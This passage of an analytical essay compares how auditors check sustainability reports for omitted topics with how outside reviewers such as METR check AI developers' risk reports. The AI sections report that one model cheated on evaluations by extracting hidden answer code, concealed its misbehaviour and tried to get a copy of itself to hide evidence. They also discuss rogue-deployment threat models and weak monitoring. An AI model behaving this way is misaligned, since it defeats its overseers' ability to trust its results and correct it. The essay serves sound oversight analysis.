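An outsider can prove that it was a mistake to leave out child labour because of its low likelihood score, since the ESRS give severity priority over likelihood for potential human rights abuses. The spill is harder to judge because no rule determines whether its likelihood should be 2 or 3. If the company had rated it 3, the score would have been 12 and the spill would have gone into the report.

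The building firm had similar freedom in estimating its chance of losing the bakery's lawsuit, but accounting rules fixed the probability at which it had to record the debt. The chocolate maker chooses both the estimate and the threshold, and readers may not learn that it considered a spill. Under the 2023 version of the ESRS, a company that left out climate change had to explain why in detail, but explanations for leaving out other topics were optional.

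### Checking the choice of topics

The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, issued ISSA 5000, a standard for assurance on sustainability reports, in November 2024. According to its *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the IAASB added more material on selecting topics and on double materiality to address EU concerns. The standard calls the assurance provider a practitioner, who need not be an accountant.

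The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the Malaysian edition of ISSA 5000, requires the practitioner to consider, before accepting the job, whether the company has a process for choosing what to report. If the company has no appropriate process, the practitioner may have to conclude that an assurance engagement is not possible. Before accepting, the practitioner must also evaluate whether the reporting criteria are suitable, which includes being complete. Criteria set by law are presumed suitable unless something suggests otherwise.

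After accepting the engagement, the practitioner must find out how the selection process works and evaluate whether the company's information system supports a report that meets the criteria. The practitioner can ask whom the company consulted, how it applied the criteria and how it filtered the results. At the chocolate maker, the practitioner might ask whether staff spoke only to cocoa buyers or also to people who know the farms. IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gives the example of a victim of child slavery in a supply chain, who will probably never read the company's report but whose interests a charity or campaigners may represent.

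The practitioner also has to consider management bias. ISSA 5000 treats the risk of bias as lower when the framework specifies in detail what to report, because management then has fewer choices to make.

To test the selection, the practitioner can start with the company's full list of possible topics and ask why it dropped some of them. Minutes of the scoring meetings might show that an environmental manager rated the spill at 3 and a director lowered it to 2. But a topic that nobody raised will not be on the list, so the practitioner also needs sources from outside the company. The IAASB guide mentions media coverage, large numbers of complaints and matters that competitors' reports commonly cover as signs that a topic may be important to readers. If three rival chocolate makers report on pesticide poisoning among farm workers, the practitioner can look for that topic on this company's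 list.

ISSA 5000 treats a material omission as a misstatement. A practitioner who comes to believe that a missing topic may make the report materially misstated must therefore keep gathering evidence until the question is settled, even in a limited assurance engagement, the less demanding kind. If the omission is material, the practitioner asks management to add the topic. If management adds it, the practitioner does further work on the new disclosure. If management refuses, or the practitioner cannot get enough evidence to decide, the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion and has the same options as a financial auditor.

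### A sound process and a complete result

A company can follow its selection process and still publish an incomplete report. The chocolate maker might hold every planned interview and document every score, yet miss the pesticide poisoning because nobody it interviewed knew about it. A practitioner who concluded only that the company had followed its process would be right, but readers would still not learn about the poisoning.

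The CSRD requires the practitioner's opinion to cover both the company's process for deciding what to report and whether the statement complies with the ESRS. Under ISSA 5000, the practitioner must also examine more than the process, because the conclusion covers the reported information, and omitting a material topic makes that information wrong. Even so, the practitioner concludes only that the report meets the criteria in all material respects, so omitting a topic that the criteria do not require is not a misstatement.

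Audits of large online platforms suggest that a higher level of assurance cannot make up for missing criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these audits to provide reasonable assurance, the same level as a financial audit. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, reports that most of the requirements concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies, which auditors could assess. But there were few criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each audit firm had to develop its own. Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits AI systems and had lobbied for the EU to base these audits on existing assurance standards, so this is an advocate's account of where the approach fell short.

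### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance. Limited assurance must be meaningful, but the standard describes it as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. The differences between the two affect how likely a practitioner is to notice a missing topic.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the company selects topics | The practitioner may rely on asking questions | The practitioner must also use other methods, such as reading documents |
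| The company's own risk assessment | The practitioner learns which risks it identified | The practitioner also evaluates how it looks for risks |
| Assessing where the report could be wrong | For each disclosure as a whole | For each assertion within a disclosure |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing has come to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement | The report meets the criteria in all material respects |

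The first difference matters because the people answering the questions also chose the topics. In a limited assurance engagement, unlike in a financial audit, asking questions can be enough to understand the selection process, though the practitioner must still design further procedures for any risks this reveals. The IAASB guide warns that a company that fails to identify any risks may have a poor process. A practitioner who has only asked about the results may find it hard to tell whether it does.

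The third difference also makes omissions easier to miss. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance has to think about completeness separately from accuracy. With limited assurance, the practitioner might rate the chocolate maker's accident figures as low risk overall without asking whether they include a warehouse run by a contractor.

One advantage of limited assurance reports is that they normally describe the practitioner's work in more detail than reasonable assurance reports do, because readers need to know how much checking lies behind the conclusion. A reader might learn, for example, that the practitioner interviewed only head office staff. According to the standard, however, the longer description can make the weaker engagement look like the more thorough one.

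### EU law after the Omnibus changes

The EU has since cut back the CSRD through the Omnibus I directive, which took effect on 18 March 2026. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million now have to report, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The CSRD would still cover the chocolate maker. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the changes into national law.

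Accountancy Europe (2026), which represents the profession, explains that limited assurance remains mandatory and that the European Commission must adopt a standard for it by 1 July 2027. The new law drops the requirement to introduce reasonable assurance standards later, according to To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules*. Until the Commission adopts its standard, practitioners can use guidelines that European audit regulators published in September 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*.

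ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 in countries that adopt it. By November 2025 Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Mexico and Pakistan had adopted it, but the IAASB said adoption by EU members depended on later regulatory decisions.

The Commission also adopted revised ESRS on 3 July 2026. The revised standards keep double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. But they cut the number of mandatory data points by more than 60%, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* by PANA, Poland's audit oversight agency. The European Commission says companies must use the revised version from the 2027 financial year and may use it for 2026.

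With fewer mandatory data points, some details whose absence would count as an omission today will no longer be required. *The European Commission has adopted the revised ESRS* (2026), by the sustainability consultancy Nexio Projects, also describes a simpler, top-down way for companies to select topics. Companies should no longer have to score hundreds of minor issues, but the practitioner may be left with a shorter record of what the company considered and rejected.

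### Evidence from the first reports

The first companies reported under the CSRD in 2025, on their 2024 financial year. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* found very few qualified conclusions. None of the assurance reports on Dutch companies in the country's three main share indices were qualified, although almost all contained an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, which draws attention to something in the company's report without qualifying the practitioner's conclusion.

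Some practitioners in PwC's sample used these and similar paragraphs to point out uncertainty in the double materiality assessment. Such a warning means that the choice of topics involved judgement, but not that the practitioner thinks a topic is missing. Counting the warnings would therefore not show how often companies left something out.

When practitioners did qualify their conclusions, the known reasons were mostly gaps within a topic. Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) lists material omissions and inconsistencies linked to Scope 3 emissions (the greenhouse gases released by a company's suppliers and customers), required metrics that companies failed to report on material topics, and incomplete disclosures under the EU's classification of green activities. A practitioner can prove such gaps by comparing the report with the ESRS, but proving that a whole topic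 is missing requires challenging the company's judgement about what is important.

Few conclusions were qualified, perhaps because companies chose their topics well, because practitioners missed omissions, or because companies corrected their reports before publishing them. Some evidence supports the last explanation. *CSRD assurance*, from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, examined how six audit firms handled their first CSRD engagements, including their work on double materiality. According to a compliance guide from Ciferi, the AFM found that assurance teams had prompted companies to correct their double materiality assessments and emissions disclosures.

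This is the best sign so far that checking the selection process can change what readers see. But it comes from the first year, when companies were new to the rules and easy mistakes were probably common. It also does not show whether the corrections added important topics or only improved the documentation.

A complete report can still be of little use. EY (2025) examined 200 of the first reports and commented that they seemed to meet compliance requirements rather than communicate meaningfully about companies' strategy and impact. A company that fears a challenge over a missing topic may add pages on minor ones, which makes the important ones harder to find. ISSA 5000 also treats obscuring material information as a misstatement, but practitioners may be slower to object to a report that contains too much.

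### Agreed-upon procedures

A company can also hire a practitioner to carry out specific tests without giving any assurance. Under ISRS 4400, the international standard for this work, the practitioner and the client agree on the tests, and the practitioner performs them and reports the findings. The client acknowledges that the tests suit the purpose. The practitioner must decline the job if the tests are clearly unsuitable, but otherwise takes no responsibility for the choice of tests.

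For example, the chocolate maker might ask a practitioner to compare 40 farm inspection certificates with its supplier register. The practitioner reports that 38 match and two have expired. This finding is precise and useful to a buyer who wants to know about certificates, but it doesn't cover farms missing from the register, and the practitioner has no duty to look for them. The practitioner states in the report that it contains no opinion or assurance conclusion, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

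With limited assurance, the practitioner chooses the tests and draws a conclusion about the company's report. If the practitioner carelessly overlooks child labour on the farms, readers can at least ask why the conclusion was clean. With agreed-upon procedures, nobody outside the company vouches for what the tests did not cover. The practitioner's reports on the two kinds of work can look alike because both list the work performed, so ISSA 5000 warns practitioners not to describe limited assurance in a way that suggests agreed-upon procedures.

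A company that wants to appear open could exploit the similarity by commissioning tests only where it expects good results. Every finding would be accurate, but readers who did not know the difference might mistake the list for a clean conclusion.

### How much protection readers get

The main argument for assurance over topic selection is that it makes a company defend its choices to somebody who can refuse a clean conclusion. The chocolate maker's director might lower the spill's score if only colleagues will see it, but hesitate if a practitioner will ask why. A practitioner who knows the industry may also notice that competitors report on a topic this company omits.

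Critics can reply that the practitioner mostly sees what management wrote down. A company that wants to avoid a topic can consult people who are unlikely to raise it, set a high threshold, and document both decisions well. With limited assurance, the practitioner may not have enough evidence to challenge either choice, since each could be reasonable on its own. The clean conclusion then makes management's selection of topics look more objective than it was.

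The strength of the protection depends largely on who else knows about the issue. If newspapers have reported child labour on the farms, the practitioner can compare those reports with the company's list and press the company to explain any omission. If only the company's own inspectors know, a practitioner who asks head office about its selection process may never see their findings. The inspection reports would help, but a practitioner giving limited assurance might not read them without a specific reason for suspicion. If nobody has yet studied whether a pesticide harms farm workers, neither level of assurance will reveal the problem.

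## What AI developers report and how outside reviewers check it

The chocolate maker decides which topics belong in its sustainability report, but it works from a published set of ten, and an outside practitioner has to examine its choice. Laws and codes name only a few dangers that AI developers must consider, and the developers largely decide for themselves which tests to run and which results are alarming.

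### Who draws up the list of risks

The EU's rules are the most specific. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", broadly those that could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

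Under that chapter, a developer must always assess four risks:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- people losing control of a model;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks by listing possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then deciding which are systemic. A regulator can cite the code if the developer's report ignores cyberattacks, but if the report ignores a danger outside the four it names, the regulator has to argue that the developer should have identified it, much as a practitioner would have to argue about the chocolate maker's chemical spill.

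The developer sends its findings to the EU's AI Office in a model report, of which the public sees at most a summary. The report includes at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these to check how the developer interpreted its tests. It cannot use them to find a test that the developer left out, just as an auditor cannot find the haulier's invoice by sampling the ledger.

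The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators test the model, but they do not have to give an opinion on whether the developer's list of risks is complete.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the risks more narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

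Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks. When they release a new frontier model (one of the largest and most capable), they must also summarise the assessments they made under that framework and state how far outsiders were involved. The law does not require an outside evaluation. If the framework does not require a particular test, the summary can omit it and still be complete.

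SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, so readers should learn that something is missing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now closely follows California's law. It gives developers less time to report a serious safety incident than California's law does, but neither law prescribes a list of tests.

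The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up the development of its successors). OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The requirement that a risk be measurable leaves out any danger for which nobody has yet invented a test, though it is reasonable because a company cannot set a threshold for an ability it cannot test.

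| Source | Risks it names | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Mass casualties or very large losses from listed kinds of incident | Thresholds and tests |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The whole list |
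| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, chemical and biological weapons | The whole list |

If a developer discovers that its new chatbot can talk large numbers of people out of voting, the EU code requires it to assess this and tell the AI Office. Under SB 53, the developer probably need not mention it, because nobody dies and the chatbot commits none of the listed crimes. OpenAI's framework would not track it either, since the April 2025 version removed persuasion from its list. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Not reporting the finding could therefore be an omission under one set of rules and acceptable under another, as with the building firm's lawsuit at a 60% chance of losing.

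A developer can also change its own rules quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might therefore have met the old one. There may be good reasons for the change, but accounting rules can take much longer to revise. The IASB published its proposals on provisions in 2024 and was still discussing them in public two years later.

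### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

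- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

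The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. It gives these as examples and does not say which other risks count. It does not tell the auditor to check whether the company has identified all the important risks.

An auditor could therefore report truthfully that a developer's filter for questions about viruses works, even if the developer does nothing to detect political manipulation.

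The accord is voluntary. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump described the accord as "morally binding." The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord contained no dates, but the administration announced some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

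Each company is thus supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards that the auditor will presumably check. ISSA 5000 requires a practitioner to evaluate whether the criteria are suitable before accepting a sustainability engagement. An AI auditor who signs in December may have to accept criteria that the client has not yet written, unless the contract lets the auditor reject them later.

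Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. One might agree a narrow scope with a friendly firm and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal qualifications for assessors, but the objection still holds, because the PCAOB has detailed rules on each of these points and the accord has none.

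The federal government also reviews some frontier models itself under a voluntary framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the government to publish it.

### Assurances that a reviewer cannot check by testing

The nonprofit METR has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of AI developers. It began mainly by testing models, but tests alone leave important questions open. A reviewer who gives a model 100 programming tasks learns how well it does on them, but not whether the developer trained it in a way that makes its written reasoning misleading, or whether staff have seen it do much better elsewhere.

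For its review of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of statements, which METR called an assurance checklist. The answers worked like the written representations that a company's management gives its auditor. They covered matters METR could not observe, and METR relied partly on them for its conclusions. But the published report redacted the wording, so readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. The wording matters because a statement such as "we know of no stronger version of this model" could be true even if a stronger version existed, provided nobody had looked for it. An audit client's representation letter is normally private too, but published standards set out its main contents.

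### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR took a broader approach in a pilot published in May 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

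Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a product launch. This closes one gap in launch-based reviews, which can miss a powerful model that a company uses internally for months without releasing it.

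The companies could not veto the final report, although some could in earlier arrangements. However, METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold them firmly to account. Information could be lost at several points.

| Stage | Who decided | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A company answers METR's questions | The company | Only the general kinds of information that it supplied |
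| A company leaves the pilot before approving any disclosures | The company | Nothing, because it could leave silently |
| A company redacts or anonymises private information | The company | That it had done so, if METR thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR chooses what to write | METR | That it left out some unflattering claims |

Letting companies withdraw without disclosure could have made the group look safer than it was. Suppose six companies had joined such a pilot and the two with the worst monitoring had withdrawn. The report would describe the other four accurately, but readers would have no way of knowing that two had left. There is no evidence that any company withdrew. An auditor's resignation from a listed company, by contrast, is normally public, and investors can ask why it happened.

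METR's redaction statement is a little like an audit opinion. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. This helps readers who trust METR's judgement, but the statement covers only what METR saw, and METR admits that deciding which redactions mattered was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note those redactions.

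METR also says that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor might make the same cuts for good reasons, but the SEC worries about similar pressures on auditors, even though the law requires companies to hire an auditor.

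### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's later review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a reviewer may need the developer's information. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

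| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared with it.

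The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

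A favourable conclusion is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one. The approval process may have worked as METR describes, and OpenAI let METR publish some unwelcome findings, including that the model had concealed its misbehaviour. But outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI would have reacted if METR had concluded the model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch serious misbehaviour. It said it might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, when auditors find fewer lost documents than they used to, audit researchers have difficulty telling whether fewer were lost or more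 went undetected.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks from its models as a group. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July and includes Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic has no plans to release. If Anthropic reported only when it released new products, it would have had no reason to mention Model 2.

The report covers three threat models, meaning accounts of how a catastrophe could happen:

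- a model acting against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting;
- AI research speeding up because models do much of the work;
- somebody using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic does not claim that these are the only risks from AI. Cyberattacks by people who misuse its models have no separate threat model, although the EU code names them and Anthropic tests for them when it releases models. A reviewer could check all three parts of the report perfectly without checking the choice of those three.

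Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Before publishing, Anthropic tried an unusual check for omissions. It gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the draft largely faithful but made three criticisms:

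- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

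The exercise started from the internal records and looked for what the report lacked, which is the right direction for a completeness test. It was quick enough to repeat before every report. But Claude was reviewing a report about Claude models, as its review acknowledged, and Anthropic chose the question and the records. If the model had been hiding something, Anthropic could not have relied on it to reveal that. The published criticisms are more persuasive than the general praise, because Anthropic had little reason to invent them.

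### The 133 million unfiltered exchanges

The same report disclosed an omission in its predecessor. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to detect and block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

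The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the people who reviewed suspicious traffic. Anyone who checked the monitoring logs would have found nothing wrong, because the logs did not contain the unfiltered exchanges. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, which served as the independent source population.

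It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message that people had sent during the period:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| **Total** | **1,197** |

Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. If Sonnet 5 missed a subtle conversation spread over several innocent-looking questions, staff would probably not have read it.

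In accounting terms, the gap was an overlooked item. Anthropic could have found it earlier, and nothing suggests that anybody hid it. Its February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, so nobody assessed them. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, much as a company restates old accounts after finding an error. It also said that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

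Outside review did not necessarily offer much protection here. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. A reviewer examining whether models can speed up AI research has no particular reason to ask which contractors' chats pass through a bioweapon filter, and can do that job well but still miss the gap.

The August report also described a second failure. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. As with many frauds, someone outside the company's own checks had noticed the problem first. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers that should have blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

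### What METR found in Anthropic's report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. In early 2026, it reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and published an appendix on the differences between its two reviews (METR, 2026). The appendix gives readers more information than a financial audit does, because corrections that an auditor obtains before publication usually stay in the audit file.

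The reviews of the August 2026 report were more critical. METR published one on 20 October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but its main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

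Two assessments can both rate a model's risk as low today but differ on next year's risk because they attribute the low rating to different causes. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if limited ability keeps it low, each better model removes some of that protection.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most direct finding about completeness in any of these reviews, because it means that the omissions made the public report more reassuring. Unlike redacting a server's name, removing several examples of failed monitoring has this effect even if the company had a sound security reason for each removal.

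In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, and found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The two statements measure different things at different dates, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met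 its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Readers cannot easily judge the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the same evidence also bears on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it, so readers at least know that the public evidence is incomplete.

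### Reviewers inside the company

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its review of the misalignment section, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR broader access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let outsiders see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

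Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

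This is a clear improvement on the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement, where OpenAI could legally have blocked a conclusion. Reviewers who can search internal documents also don't depend on a questionnaire, so they are more likely to find something nobody thought to tell them about, such as a test that was left out of the report. However, unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to be there, METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it could presumably lose its access if the company changed its mind. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to admit several evaluators with different expertise and never to make payment depend on their findings.

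### Staff who talk to reviewers

Documents show only what somebody wrote down, so reviewers also need to talk to staff. An engineer may remember an alarming test that the team abandoned before anyone recorded a result. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' worries about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A reviewer who had spoken to those employees might have known to investigate their concerns.

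In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can have such conversations. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

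The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to stop staff from passing trade secrets or customers' data to a reviewer, even one it has invited, and OpenAI may have had evidence that staff did this. Or managers may have applied a vague confidentiality rule to people who had told a reviewer something inconvenient. Either way, other employees may now be less willing to volunteer information, particularly if they do not know what they are allowed to share. An employee who thinks a report omits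 a worrying test might wait for METR to ask about it, and METR may not know that the test exists.

The law gives such an employee limited help. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. In a financial audit, management must agree at the start to give the auditor unrestricted access to staff, and the auditor can withhold a clean opinion if management refuses that access. Anthropic says it encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, but this is company policy, and no law or auditing standard requires other developers to adopt it.

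## Which parts of the audit model could apply to AI evaluations

Financial auditors look for missing debts by combining management's signed statement with tests they choose themselves, records from outside the ledger and a review of events after the year end. They also tell readers what they could not check. AI reviewers already have some of these tools, mostly because certain developers agreed to provide them.

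| Part of the audit | What it needs | What AI reviewers have now | Omissions it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed completeness statement | Precise wording, and a consequence for lying or refusing to sign | Private checklists with no standard wording | Withheld items, mostly after they come to light |
| Reviewer-chosen procedures | Access, time and freedom from the developer's approval | Whatever the contract allows | Overlooked items and some withheld ones |
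| Independent source population | Records in which an omitted test would still appear | Computing logs and internal messages, which the developer controls | Withheld and overlooked tests |
| Review of later events | A cut-off date and a duty to pass on new information | Public incidents and whatever the developer shares | Overlooked items, and unforeseen ones once they appear |
| Published scope limitations | A right to publish without a veto | Whatever the reviewer has negotiated | None directly, but readers learn where something could be missing |

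### A signed statement

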